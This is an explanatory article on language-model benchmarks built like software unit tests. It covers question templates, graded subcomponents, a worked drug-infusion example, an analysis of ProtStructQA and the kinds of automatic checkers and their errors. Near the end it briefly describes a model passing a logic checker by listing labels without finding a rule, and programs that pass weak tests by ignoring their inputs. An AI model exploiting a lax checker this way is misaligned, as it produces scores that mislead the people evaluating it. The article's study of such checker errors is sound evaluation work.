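# Benchmarks for language models built like unit tests: question templates, graded subcomponents and automatic checkers

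## Unit tests, and how the idea reached language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write. A benchmark is a set of problems researchers use to compare such models. Some benchmarks are built like the test suites that programmers write for ordinary software. They use templates, which are questions with blanks, stored with rules for filling the blanks and a way to compute the right answers. Each template produces many versions of the same problem. Every version asks for several answers, and a program called a checker passes or fails each one separately. This design is modeled on the unit test, a term already in use in 1964, when programmers working on the Mercury space project tested separate pieces of code before joining them.

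### The software unit test

A unit test checks one small behaviour of a program. Google uses the term for tests of something like a single class or method, which are named building blocks of code. Bender gives a simple example in *Testing Overview*, a chapter of the company's book on software engineering. The test has a calculator program subtract 5 from 2. The expected result, −3, is written into the test as a constant. The last line, called an assertion, compares the program's result with that constant, and the test fails if they differ. Nobody needs to look at the output unless the test fails, so it can run again after every change to the code. Baral and Offutt (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, describe automated tests that run hundreds or thousands of times, hourly or even continuously.

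Bender's main evidence that testing helps is the history of the server behind Google Search. The project was in trouble in 2005, and at one point engineers had to withdraw more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead then required tests with every change, and within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half, even though the team was making a record number of changes. This is one company's account of one team, with no comparison group.

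Google's engineers care most that a test is fast and deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same result. Their "small" tests therefore run in a single process and may not access the disk or the network. Bender warns that if even a few of a couple of hundred tests fail at random, tracking down the causes becomes a serious drain, and engineers who stop trusting a suite work around it. A question to a language model on a company's servers breaks these rules because it goes over the network, is slow by the standards of a unit test, and may get a differently worded answer the next time.

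### Why the expected result is the hard part

Anyone can subtract 5 from 2, but the correct output of most programs is harder to work out. Software engineers call any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the oracle as the bottleneck of the whole field. Researchers had spent nearly four decades developing ways to generate test inputs automatically, but those methods don't determine whether the program's outputs for those inputs are correct.

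Barr and colleagues also define precisely the two ways an oracle can go wrong. Let D be the oracle and G a judge who is always right. D is sound if every answer a that it accepts is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts every correct answer, G(a) ⇒ D(a). An unsound oracle accepts some wrong answers (false acceptance), and an incomplete one rejects some right answers (false rejection). In general an oracle cannot be both sound and complete, and outside trivial cases nobody has G to compare it with.

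Programmers have several ways around the problem. They can write a formal specification, compare the program with an earlier version of itself, or check only for obvious faults such as crashes. They can also use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs without knowing the correct value of either. For example, a search for flights under $300 should never return more flights than the same search with no price limit. When none of these methods works, a person has to judge the output, and the cost of that person's time limits how much testing gets done.

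*Canon TDD*, an essay in the programmer Kent Beck's newsletter, says it is a mistake to copy a program's output into a test as the expected result, because doing so removes the double check that gives the test much of its value. Benchmark authors take a similar shortcut when they let a language model write the answer key. AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks*, a guide for software developers, has a model invent test messages for a medical chatbot and label them. The model labels some requests for a repeat prescription "emergency" and some emergencies "refill", and small models make such errors more often. The guide then suggests using a stronger model to check the key.

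Language models make the oracle problem worse. The thesis *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that these models accept any sentence as input and give varied, human-like output, so a program has trouble recognising a failure. For example, two good summaries of the same article may have almost no phrases in common.

### The usual ways of testing a language model

Most benchmarks are a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Once the list is written, running it takes little more than the model's computing time and produces a single percentage. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that the test questions often share the biases of the training data, which inflates the score, and that one overall number does not help a developer find out where the model fails. A fixed public list can also leak into the training data, which researchers call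 contamination. *BenchBench* (2026), a study of benchmarks that language models write, adds other effects that a single score does not show, including the format of the questions and biases involving a model's own questions or those of related models.

Human graders can assess essays, diagnoses and conversations, which no answer key covers, but they are slow and expensive, and they have to be paid again for every new model. Bender similarly argues that testing every feature of a software product by hand does not scale.

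A model grader, a language model that judges another model's answers, is a cheaper substitute for human graders. It can grade free text without fatigue, but its error rate is unknown until somebody compares its verdicts with those of people, which brings back part of the expense. Where possible, the AI Alliance guide avoids the need for a model grader. It describes a chatbot that returns a label such as "refill" instead of a sentence, so ordinary code can compare the label with the answer key. Most of the benchmarks below also restrict the form of the answer so that a simple program can check it.

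### From toy tasks to personal suites

In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), Weston, Bordes and colleagues explicitly compared their approach to software testing. Their bAbI tasks, built at Facebook's AI laboratory, are 20 sets of very simple reading questions. Each task is meant to be a "leaf" test that checks one skill as simply as possible and is as independent of the other tasks as possible. In one task, a model reads a sentence that places Mary in the office and must answer where she is. Others require combining two facts, counting, or finding a route from the den to the kitchen.

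The answers come from a simulation. A small program moves characters around an artificial world, as in a text adventure game, turns the events into sentences, and reads the true answer off the state of that world. This removes the oracle problem. Answers are one word or a short list, so each is marked right or wrong. The drawback is a tiny language of about 150 words, typically with four characters, six places and three objects in a task.

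Weston and colleagues trained each system on 1,000 questions per task, tested it on another 1,000, and counted 95% accuracy as a pass, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Their best system averaged 93% and passed 16 of the 20 tasks, but it scored 85% on counting and only 36% on finding a path, which the average alone would not have shown. They warned that a system that passes every task may still be far from understanding text, although one that fails a task will probably fail real problems that need the same reasoning.

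In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022) found that newer models solved the original bAbI tasks with over 99% accuracy. They then wrote questions that combined skills the models had encountered only separately, such as following an object and working out whom "he" refers to. Accuracy fell by 20 to 50% for models with prior training on general text and by 50 to 80% for those without it. The original tasks had shown no difference between the two groups. Weston and colleagues had planned for later tests of combined skills and published their generator so that others could write them, but each task ran from its own hard-coded script, and bAbI stayed mostly unchanged.

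Ribeiro and colleagues turned the comparison with unit tests into CheckList, a method for testing existing models, even if the tester doesn't know how they work inside. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test.

A minimum functionality test, the type most like a unit test, is a batch of easy examples with known answers. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", for example, combines words from lists in every possible way to produce negative sentences such as "I didn't love the food". An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing the city in a complaint to an airline, and fails the model if its judgement changes. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way. For example, after the tester adds "You are lame"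 to a tweet, the model must not rate the tweet as more positive. Invariance and directional expectation tests are metamorphic tests, so they work on unlabelled text.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial services that classify text as positive or negative, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives some of the failure rates, in percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
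|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Invariance: change the place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

BERT was 91.5% accurate on the sentences with a negation in its ordinary benchmark, but it failed 84.8% of these simple ones. Expected results are also easy to get wrong. The list of tests gives "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." as an example of a negative sentence, which is presumably a mistake, at least in the printed table.

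Two user studies followed. In the first, the Microsoft team behind the commercial service spent about five hours with the method. They came up with roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many previously unknown bugs in a product they already tested heavily. In the second, 18 people had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked unaided wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Another six, who had only the list of capabilities, wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. The last six, who had both the list and templates, wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs. They averaged 198 examples per test, compared with 5 for the group that had only the list. Most of the gain in bugs found therefore came from the list. Adding templates raised the average by less than one bug per person, a difference well within the spread of such small groups.

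Researchers have also applied invariance testing to later models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports on four of them, each of which answered 4,473 altered questions. Six families of alterations leave the right answer unchanged, and a program accepts any number within 0.1% of it. Another family tests the limits of what the model knows. Its questions have no single correct number, and a model grader scores the responses on a four-point scale.

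The LMentry paper also uses the name, describing its set of 25 tasks, with three templates each, as a "unit test" for language models.

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) contains nearly 100 tests taken from Carlini's own conversations with chatbots. They include translating a Python function into faster C, turning English into database queries, and explaining a hard-to-read line of code. Each test is a short chain of steps, such as sending the question, extracting the code from the reply, running it in an isolated environment, and looking for a certain string in the output. Running the code is a good check because it accepts any program that works, however the model wrote it. Carlini used other checks where this one wasn't available. For example, when a program should draw an American flag, a second model looks at the picture and names the country.

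Each of Carlini's tests is a single question with no blanks to fill. He does not mind if a model has memorised the answer, as long as it is right. He says the benchmark is for his own use and does not measure general ability. He offers other people a small language for writing tests, so that they can add the questions they care about.

### Two meanings of the comparison

People who compare benchmarks to unit tests can mean two different things. Ribeiro and colleagues mean narrow tests that any good model should pass every time. A perfect score is then normal, and the test is useful when a new version of the model fails it.

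Others use "unit tests" to mean tests that today's models fail. They argue that the popular benchmarks reward small gains at things models already do very well, such as recalling facts and summarising, and that a benchmark on which the best systems do badly would steer researchers towards large improvements. The favourite example in 2024 was SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The leading system at the time solved about one in eight of them.

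Test-driven development, as *Canon TDD* describes it, combines the two meanings. The programmer writes a failing test, then changes the code until it passes while keeping all the earlier tests passing. Each test starts as a target and later becomes a guard against regressions. The difference matters more for benchmarks, because a benchmark that every model passes can no longer distinguish between them, a problem researchers call saturation. The bAbI tasks were a target in 2015, but by 2022 they could serve only as a guard.

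### Three claims for the design

The first claim is that once someone has written a template and its checker, producing another version of the question and grading the answer take almost no extra work. Ribeiro and colleagues report creating a complete test suite for sentiment analysis in a day. Running the models takes additional time. A suite of 100 narrow tests with 100 examples each, the size assumed in the AI Alliance guide, requires 10,000 model calls for every full run.

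A benchmark built like unit tests is also supposed to be repeatable, so that anyone can put the same questions to another model or a later version and grade the answers by the same rule. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, describe their evaluation as deterministic and reproducible. They turn expert guidelines into multiple-choice questions and dialogues that a program can grade. Even with a fixed grading rule, a model may answer the same question differently on another run.

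The boldest claim for the design is that it transfers to other fields of expertise. Chen and colleagues applied theirs to teaching, dietetics and caregiving. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text in which students build a small benchmark for a specialist field, calls its approach "fully transferable" to any area with clear evaluation criteria. A field meets that condition only if its experts can define a right answer precisely enough for a program to check answers against it, which is again the problem of specifying the expected result.

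## How a template and its subcomponents are built

To fix the expected result in advance, the author of a benchmark writes a template. A full template is a record with six entries:

- the wording of the question, with blanks in it
- the slots, which are the blanks, and the values each one may take
- the constraints, which rule out certain combinations of values
- the reference solution, a program or formula that computes the right answers from the values
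- the subcomponents, which are the parts of the question that have their own answers and their own grades
- a checker for each subcomponent

A program fills every slot with an allowed value. The result is an instance, one concrete question with known answers.

Published benchmarks store this record in different forms. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) rewrites questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as a prompt, a list of allowed values and a formula. *EternalMath* (2026) uses a language model to turn results from new mathematics papers into templates. Each template is a small structured file with an identifier, the problem text, a worked solution in words and the same solution as runnable code. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a template is a Python program that picks the values, calculates every quantity, and writes both the question and the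 worked solution. Since one calculation produces both, every intermediate quantity is available for grading.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) defines a template as a text with gaps and a rule for each gap. Its questions consist of a situation, a prompt and a list of answer options. In a benchmark built like unit tests, a subcomponent is something the model has to answer. People sometimes also use the word for pieces like the situation, prompt and options, which the model doesn't answer separately.

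### A drug infusion from start to finish

Doctors often give a drug through a drip at a constant rate. Textbook formulas tell them how large a first dose to give, how fast to run the drip, how quickly the body removes the drug, and how long the drug takes to build up without a first dose. A template for these four calculations could have this wording:

> A doctor gives a patient a drug by continuous intravenous infusion. Assume a one-compartment model with first-order elimination. The target steady-state concentration is {C} mg/L, the volume of distribution is {V} L and the clearance is {CL} L/h. Give (a) the loading dose in mg, (b) the maintenance rate in mg/h, (c) the half-life in hours, and (d) the time in hours to reach 90% of the steady-state concentration if the doctor gives no loading dose.

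The one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-stirred tank of V litres. First-order elimination means that the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to the amount present. Clearance, CL, is the volume of fluid the body clears of the drug each hour, so the constant of proportionality is k = CL/V. If the drip adds R milligrams an hour, the amount A in the tank changes at the rate

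dA/dt = R − kA.

At steady state the two terms balance, so R = kA. Since A = C × V, the maintenance rate is C × CL. To reach the target at once, the doctor needs a loading dose of C × V. After the drip stops, the amount falls as e^(−kt) and halves when t = ln 2 / k.

For the last answer, the tank starts empty. SOWISO's *Limited exponential growth*, a mathematics teaching page, gives the concentration during such an infusion as C(t) = Css(1 − e^(−kt)), where Css is the steady-state concentration. The concentration reaches 90% of Css when e^(−kt) = 0.1, so t = ln 10 / k.

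The table shows the formulas and two instances. The first has a target of 10 mg/L, a volume of 40 L and a clearance of 5 L/h. The second has 15 mg/L, 30 L and 2.6 L/h.

| Subcomponent | Formula | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading dose | C × V | 400 mg | 450 mg |
| Maintenance rate | C × CL | 50 mg/h | 39 mg/h |
| Half-life | 0.693 × V/CL | 5.5 h | 8.0 h |
| Time to 90% without a loading dose | 2.303 × V/CL | 18.4 h | 26.6 h |

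The second instance uses the volume and clearance of a real drug, the asthma medicine theophylline. These values come from D. J. Birkett's article *Pharmacokinetics made easy 11 designing dose regimens*, which also gives theophylline's useful range as 10 to 20 mg/L.

Each answer is a number, so each checker can be a few lines of code that accept anything within, for example, 2% of the reference solution. This tolerance allows for rounding and for a model that uses 0.7 in place of 0.693.

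Several phrases in the template ensure that the question has only one right answer. Birkett's rule is that a drug takes three to five half-lives to reach steady state, which is 16.6 to 27.7 hours in the template's first instance. A question that asked only for "the time to steady state" would therefore have no single answer, so the template specifies 90%. It also has to rule out a loading dose, because the right one would bring the patient to the target immediately, making the answer to (d) zero.

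The question also has to state the model of the body. According to *Perioperative Acetaminophen Dosing in Obese Children*, one compartment is usually enough for oral paracetamol, but intravenous paracetamol needs more compartments. Without the question's second sentence, a pharmacologist could reasonably object to all four answers.

### Keeping out impossible patients

Suppose the slots allow targets of 5 to 20 mg/L, volumes of 10 to 60 L and clearances of 1 to 10 L/h. Values that are reasonable separately can still combine to give an unsuitable half-life. A volume of 10 L with a clearance of 10 L/h gives a half-life of 42 minutes, and 60 L with 1 L/h gives one of 42 hours. Neither suits a template about patients on a drug like theophylline, which has a half-life of about 8 hours in Birkett's adult example and 4 hours in children. The template therefore requires the half-life, 0.693 × V/CL,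 to be between 3 and 12 hours. The program draws a volume and a clearance, calculates the half-life, and draws again if it falls outside these limits.

Writing such a constraint requires knowledge of the subject. For example, Birkett calculates the loading dose of phenobarbitone, an epilepsy drug, for a target concentration of 30 mg/L and a volume of distribution of 50 L. The formula gives 1.5 g, which would kill a patient not already used to the drug.

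One of the GSM8K templates in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* lacks a constraint of this sort. The task is to find the combined length of the remoras, small fish that cling to larger animals, as a percentage of the length of the animal they are attached to. At the top of the allowed ranges, 360 remoras cling to a dolphin 15,750 feet long, or nearly three miles. The reference answer, 4%, is still correct. It is unclear whether such a question would confuse a model, but a reader would suspect a misprint.

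The dolphin is so long because the template's program first picks the ratio between the two lengths from a list of five, then calculates the animal's length to fit. This keeps the answers tidy. It also means that the 90,000 possible instances share five answers, so a model that always replied "10%" would be right about a fifth of the time.

*Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (Bogdan, 2026) describes a system that writes mathematics questions for two English secondary schools. It works backwards from the answer, with less repetition. For a pair of simultaneous equations, the program draws the solution at random, say x = 7 and y = 6, then draws the coefficients and calculates the right-hand sides, giving 3x + 6y = 57 and 4x − 2y = 16. A constraint excludes parallel lines and solutions containing zero. Eight draws from this template gave eight valid questions with seven different answers. A language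 model writes the template but is not allowed to choose the numbers, which ordinary code generates.

### Which differences should matter

Psychologists have generated test questions from templates since the 1970s. They call a feature that the template varies a "radical" if it changes how hard the question is, and an "incidental" if it should make no difference to the difficulty. Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck (2026), in *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*, give the example of memorising a list of numbers. The number of digits is a radical, because three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The choice of digits is an incidental, as long as the program leaves out easy numbers such as 222.

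In the infusion template, the patient's name and the choice between "a doctor" and "a nurse" would be incidentals. The units are a radical, because if the question gives the clearance as 83.3 mL/min instead of 5 L/h, the model has to convert it first, and an error there makes three of the four answers wrong. The number of decimal places is probably also a radical, at least for a model that does arithmetic without a calculator.

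The name of the drug in a question carries information. A model that has read about theophylline may recall its usual half-life and give that as the answer, without using the volume and clearance in the question. Doing the same with phenobarbitone, whose half-life is about four days, gives a badly wrong answer. It is safer to write "a drug" than to name one.

In their review, *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, Sommer and Arendasy (2025) report that even experienced subject experts cannot always tell what makes a question hard. They call questions that differ only in incidentals isomorphs, or clones, and these should be equally difficult. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* tested this with a set of picture puzzles. Changing how the wrong options were constructed lowered people's accuracy by an estimated 19.9%. The features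 modelled in the analysis left about 35% of the variation in difficulty between clones unexplained.

In other tests the effect is smaller. Jahn and colleagues studied a memory test in which people learn 20 pairs of emblems and frames, with random pairing and layout. In an earlier study of the same test, people remembered nine or ten pairs on average, and two layouts of medium difficulty differed by about one pair. Jahn and colleagues found that incidentals had little effect.

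Those results come from people. *EngTrace* tested eleven language models on 275 reworded instances. No model's score changed by a statistically significant amount, and for nine of them the test ruled out a change of more than 0.05 in either direction. Wording seems to be close to a true incidental there. The numbers are not always incidental, because in some EngTrace templates they determine which physical equation applies. Instances of such a template can be quite different problems, so their average score depends on how many of each the program happened to draw. The simplest remedy is to record which equation applies to each instance and report the scores for each equation separately.

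### Seeds and stored paraphrases

A computer makes its "random" choices with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same choices and therefore the same instance. Anyone with the published templates, code and seeds can regenerate exactly the same questions, or use a new seed to generate new ones.

Giving each instance its own seed helps keep the questions stable. If the whole suite runs from a single seed, adding one slot to an early template shifts every later draw and changes all the questions after it. Updating the code can have a similar effect, so the finished instances are worth saving along with the seeds.

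The seed does not affect the model's answer. A new seed doesn't help much once people know the template. Sommer and Arendasy point out that leaking an examination's template compromises every question made from it.

Many templates have several paraphrases so that the result does not depend on one wording. A language model can write them in seconds, but authors keep them in a fixed list, because questions reworded during the test would differ between runs and nobody would have checked them. The seed determines which paraphrase each instance uses, and authors record it so that, if a model does badly, they can see whether one wording is responsible.

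A person still has to read the list of paraphrases. "How long until the drug reaches steady state?" sounds like a fair paraphrase of part (d) of the infusion question, but it doesn't mention the 90% or say that there is no loading dose. The reference solution, which is right for the other wordings, would therefore be wrong for this one.

### One skill per subcomponent

The loading dose depends on the volume and not on the clearance, and the reverse is true of the maintenance rate. In the first instance, a model that confuses volume with clearance answers 50 mg and 400 mg/h. Both answers fail, and together they indicate this mistake. If only the rate is wrong, the error has a different cause.

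The half-life and the time to 90% of steady state are harder to score separately. Both depend on V/CL, so a model that inverts the ratio loses two marks for one mistake. The author could ask for the time in half-lives, which would test only the logarithm, but the answer would then be 3.32 in every instance and a model could memorize it. Making the percentage a slot avoids a fixed answer, since the times to 80%, 90% and 95% of steady state are 2.32, 3.32 and 4.32 half-lives.

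Some questions need several skills at once. For example, the total amount of drug given in the first 24 hours is the loading dose plus 24 hours of the drip, or 1,600 mg in the template's first instance. A wrong total does not show which part went wrong, but the question does test whether the model can combine the parts. The bAbI tasks showed that models can pass tests of the separate skills and still fail to combine them. An author may well want to include the total, as long as it counts as a test of combining, and can decide separately how to add up the marks.

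Changing the story can also test one piece of understanding. *Pharmacokinetics in children with chronic kidney disease* explains that when kidney disease lowers a drug's clearance, the patient needs a lower maintenance dose or longer gaps between doses. The loading dose changes only if the volume of distribution also changes. A template could halve the clearance and require both doses again. In the first instance, the drip falls to 25 mg/h, the half-life doubles to 11.1 hours, and the loading dose stays at 400 mg. A model that halves both doses is applying a rule of thumb about kidney disease without understanding the reason for it.

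Grading subcomponents separately gives extra information only if some answers earn credit for one subcomponent but not another. Bogdan's templates name the skill used at each step, so a marker can credit each step separately. Of 16,083 marked attempts by pupils, 11,006 involved a single named skill. Another 4,156 involved several, but the pupil got credit for all of them or for none. Only the remaining 921 attempts, or 5.7%, earned credit for some skills but not others. The questions were mostly shallow, so this share may differ for other templates, but an author can run the same count on any suite.

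### One error, every instance

Suppose the infusion template omits the factor 0.693 and calculates the half-life as V/CL. The answer key then gives 8.0 hours instead of 5.5 for the first instance, and 11.5 instead of 8.0 for the second. Correct answers to part (c) are marked wrong in every instance. Generating a thousand more instances makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the error. In a fixed list of a thousand separately written questions, one mistake in the key would affect only one question.

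Recalculating an answer with the same formula cannot show that the formula is right. Bogdan recomputed the answers to 6,574 stored questions and got the stored answer every time, which shows only that the stored values were undamaged. Bogdan had already removed a check of this kind from the system that produces the questions, because it could fail only when the software itself broke down.

A useful check computes the answer by a different method. For the infusion, a short program can simulate the drip minute by minute and record when the concentration passes 9 mg/L, which should be after about 18.4 hours. The author can also use a metamorphic test, which checks that doubling the target concentration doubles both doses and leaves both times unchanged. This test would not detect the missing 0.693, because V/CL does not depend on the target either. The simulation would detect it if it also tracked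 the concentration after the drip stops.

Language models that fill slots make more scattered errors. Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o write many of the values in their 30,000 tests, such as a manager's task with no numbers. They checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that might matter. Because such errors occur more or less at random across instances, a larger sample at least gives a fair estimate of how common they are.

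### ProtStructQA taken apart

*ProtStructQA* (Mandiga, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a large benchmark about the shapes of proteins, built from only 31 templates. A protein is a long chain of small units called residues, folded into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts where each residue lies and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The benchmark uses 10,000 AlphaFold predictions for proteins from humans, mice, fruit flies and chickens.

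Six families of templates cover confidence, distances, the expected error in the relative position of two regions, exposure to surrounding water, local shapes such as helices, and contacts between residues. A seventh family combines the other six. Each template contains the answer type, the rules for legal values, a list of paraphrases, and a program in a small formal language with 30 basic operations.

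Mandiga and colleagues trace one question through all the steps. The generator picks a human protein with 253 residues and a template for the average confidence over a stretch of the chain. Stretches can be 20 to 80 residues long, and the generator draws positions 60 to 121. It then runs the filled program, `mean_plddt(range(60, 121))`, which returns 91.54. After that, it chooses a wording, paraphrase 12 from a list of 30: "Over positions 60-121, what is the average per-residue pLDDT?" It saves the question with its values, program, answer and paraphrase number. With the published seeds, every step after the templates and paraphrases are written can be repeated. The full release has 382,200 questions, and the evaluation uses 32,357 of them.

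Each question has a single answer, so the benchmark has no subcomponents. One of the prompts has the model decide on the type of answer, then the operation, then the part of the protein, then any cut-off value. These decisions could have been subcomponents, with a checker grading each one against the stored program.

#### How its authors checked the answers

They recomputed many answers with independent software, and all 249 distances and all 500 confidence values in the samples agreed. Two standard methods for classifying local shape as helix, strand or coil agreed on only 79.6% of residues. The "correct" shape of a residue therefore depends partly on the method, much as the time to steady state depends on the percentage chosen.

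Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the paraphrases and the team reviewed them. An automatic check of 3,500 questions then confirmed that each one contained every number in its stored program and at least one word typical of its family. Mandiga and colleagues acknowledge that this test is weak. One of their own examples, "Average AlphaFold pLDDT, 75 to 130?", would pass even though it is a poor question. The numbers are positions in the chain, but a small model took 75 as a confidence score. A human reader can work out that a score cannot be 130.

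#### What the models did

The models were four versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two of Gemma-3, all small and available for anyone to download. They received a short summary instead of the protein's coordinates. In most of the methods, they had to write a program in the benchmark's language, which the benchmark then ran, so the score mainly measures how well they translate English into that language. The paper is not quite consistent about this, because one of its examples describes a model doing the arithmetic in prose.

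The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three methods: answering directly, reasoning step by step first, and using tools over several turns. "Known templates" are questions from the first six families about proteins that were not in the examples. "Combinations" are questions from the seventh family.

| Qwen3 model | Known templates: direct | Step by step | Tools | Combinations: direct | Step by step | Tools |
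|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.2 | 20.2 | 27.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 43.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.4 | 26.5 | 51.8 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 41.8 |
| 4 billion | 69.6 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 46.1 | 87.6 | 33.9 |
| 8 billion | 67.7 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 86.1 | 38.1 |

Mandiga and colleagues' main finding is that the best method changes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Models up to 1.7 billion do best with tools, and step-by-step reasoning helps them little or slightly hurts them. From 4 billion, step-by-step reasoning works best. The same reversal appears with Gemma-3, although at 1 billion parameters tools beat direct answers by only 0.4 points overall (13.1% against 12.7%).

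Much of the jump comes from writing valid programs more often. With step-by-step reasoning on the known templates, the 1.7-billion-parameter model failed to produce a usable answer 68.4% of the time, and the 4-billion-parameter model 13.4%. When the models did write a valid program, the smaller one was right about 84% of the time and the larger one about 94%. Those may have been the easier questions, but the smaller model's score of 26.5% is still a misleading measure of how much it understood.

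Forcing the model to write valid programs and taking a vote among three of them helped with some families but not others. For the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning, accuracy on the expected-error family rose from 52.7% to 75.4%. Accuracy on the combinations fell from 86.1% to 74.6% because the model often failed to finish the longer programs.

#### What the variations tested

Some of the variations, such as the protein's species, had little effect on accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% on human proteins and 81.3% on those of the other species. This is expected, because the program for averaging over positions 60 to 121, for example, is the same for any species.

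Most of the 4,357 "hard negatives" were no harder than ordinary questions, although they were meant to be. About 95% of them are questions with new values drawn until the answer changed, so they are simply new instances. The other 219 change only a cut-off, by just enough to change the answer. These were harder for every model and every method, by 10 points on average.

Only two of the three combination templates behind the set of 6,000 questions are new. The third tests whether some stretch of the protein has both high confidence and many contacts. The contacts family already has a template for this, with the confidence cut-off fixed at 80, and that template may serve as an example in the prompt.

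With tools, the 8-billion-parameter model scored nearly 100% on the template with the near-duplicate, about 13% on another and roughly 0% on the third. The average, 38.1%, is not close to any of these scores. Mandiga and colleagues give it a margin of error of 1.2 points, which is right for further questions from the same three templates, but the model's score on a fourth template could be almost anything.

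They attribute the 13% to format, saying the model identified the right residues but wrote a sentence where the checker needed a list. Their printed example, from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, does not quite support this. The right answer was residue 188 alone, but the model's sentence named all the residues from 188 to 293, so even a checker that could parse the sentence would have had to mark it wrong.

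The checker's tolerance for decimal answers is too loose for one template. It accepts an answer within 0.5 or 5% of the correct value, whichever is larger. This is sensible for a distance of 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), but not for contact density, the fraction of residue pairs in a stretch of the protein that touch each other, which is always between 0 and 1. An answer of 0.5 therefore always passes, and a program that measures the wrong stretch will usually pass too. The contact density template accounts for 8,941 questions, about 3% of those in the pools from which the evaluation draws.

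## Automatic checkers and how often they are wrong

ProtStructQA's loose tolerance for contact density leads its checker to accept wrong answers. Many other checkers more often err by rejecting correct ones. Which error a checker tends to make depends mostly on what it compares and who wrote it.

### Six kinds of checker

The simplest checker extracts the answer from the model's response, normalises it (for example, by removing spaces and lowercasing letters), and checks whether the text exactly matches the reference answer. In the infusion example, normalising makes the loading doses "400 MG" and "400mg" match, but the checker still wrongly rejects "0.4 g", which is the same dose. Normalising can also remove a real difference, since lowercasing makes 5 mW and 5 MW identical, although the second is a billion times the first.

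A numerical checker reads the answer as a number and accepts it if it is within a set tolerance of the reference value. The tolerance can be absolute, meaning a fixed distance such as 0.5, or relative, meaning a fraction of the reference value. With a relative tolerance of 2%, any half-life from 5.43 to 5.66 hours passes in the first instance of the infusion template. A model that rounds to "about 6 hours" fails, so the question should state the required precision. A tolerance of 25% would accept 6 hours, but it would also accept 22.2 hours for part (d), where the right answer is 18.4. A model can get 22.2 without doing the calculation by using the rule of thumb that steady state takes about four half-lives.

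Units cause larger errors. A model may correctly give the maintenance rate of 50 mg/h as 0.83 mg/min, but a checker that compares only the number rejects it. The same checker accepts "50 mg/min", which is sixty times too fast. The author can make the checker convert units, or tell the model to return a bare number in mg/h. The bare number is easier to check, but the score then depends partly on whether the model follows formatting instructions.

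For formulas, a symbolic checker parses both expressions, subtracts one from the other, and uses algebra software to see whether the difference simplifies to zero. It would accept the infusion's concentration formula as either Css(1 − e^(−kt)) or Css − Css·e^(−kt). If the software cannot parse an answer, most benchmarks count it as wrong. Checking only for equivalence can also let wrong answers pass when the form of the answer matters. For example, a model asked to factorise x² − 1 can return x² − 1 unchanged and pass.

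If the answer is a program, the checker runs it on chosen inputs. For example, if a model has to write a function that calculates the half-life and every test uses a clearance of 5 L/h, a program that ignores the clearance it is given and always uses 5 will pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. In one study, of a well-known set of programming problems called HumanEval, increasing the number of tests 80-fold lowered models' scores by up to 19 to 29%. Adding tests can also cause the checker to reject more correct programs. In MBPP, another set of programming problems, only about half of the programs that passed the old tests and failed the new ones turned out to be wrong.

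When a question has many right answers, the checker tests whether the answer satisfies the stated constraints. For example, the model could choose a loading dose and a rate that keep the theophylline patient's concentration between 10 and 20 mg/L for 24 hours. The checker has to calculate the concentration over the whole period. A loading dose of 1,500 mg followed by 39 mg/h gives 50 mg/L at the start and 19.4 mg/L after 24 hours, so a checker that tests only the final value wrongly passes it. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark with a similar gap. Its checker tests only whether a proposed rule gives the right labels to a set of examples, and on up to 74% of the hard tasks one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

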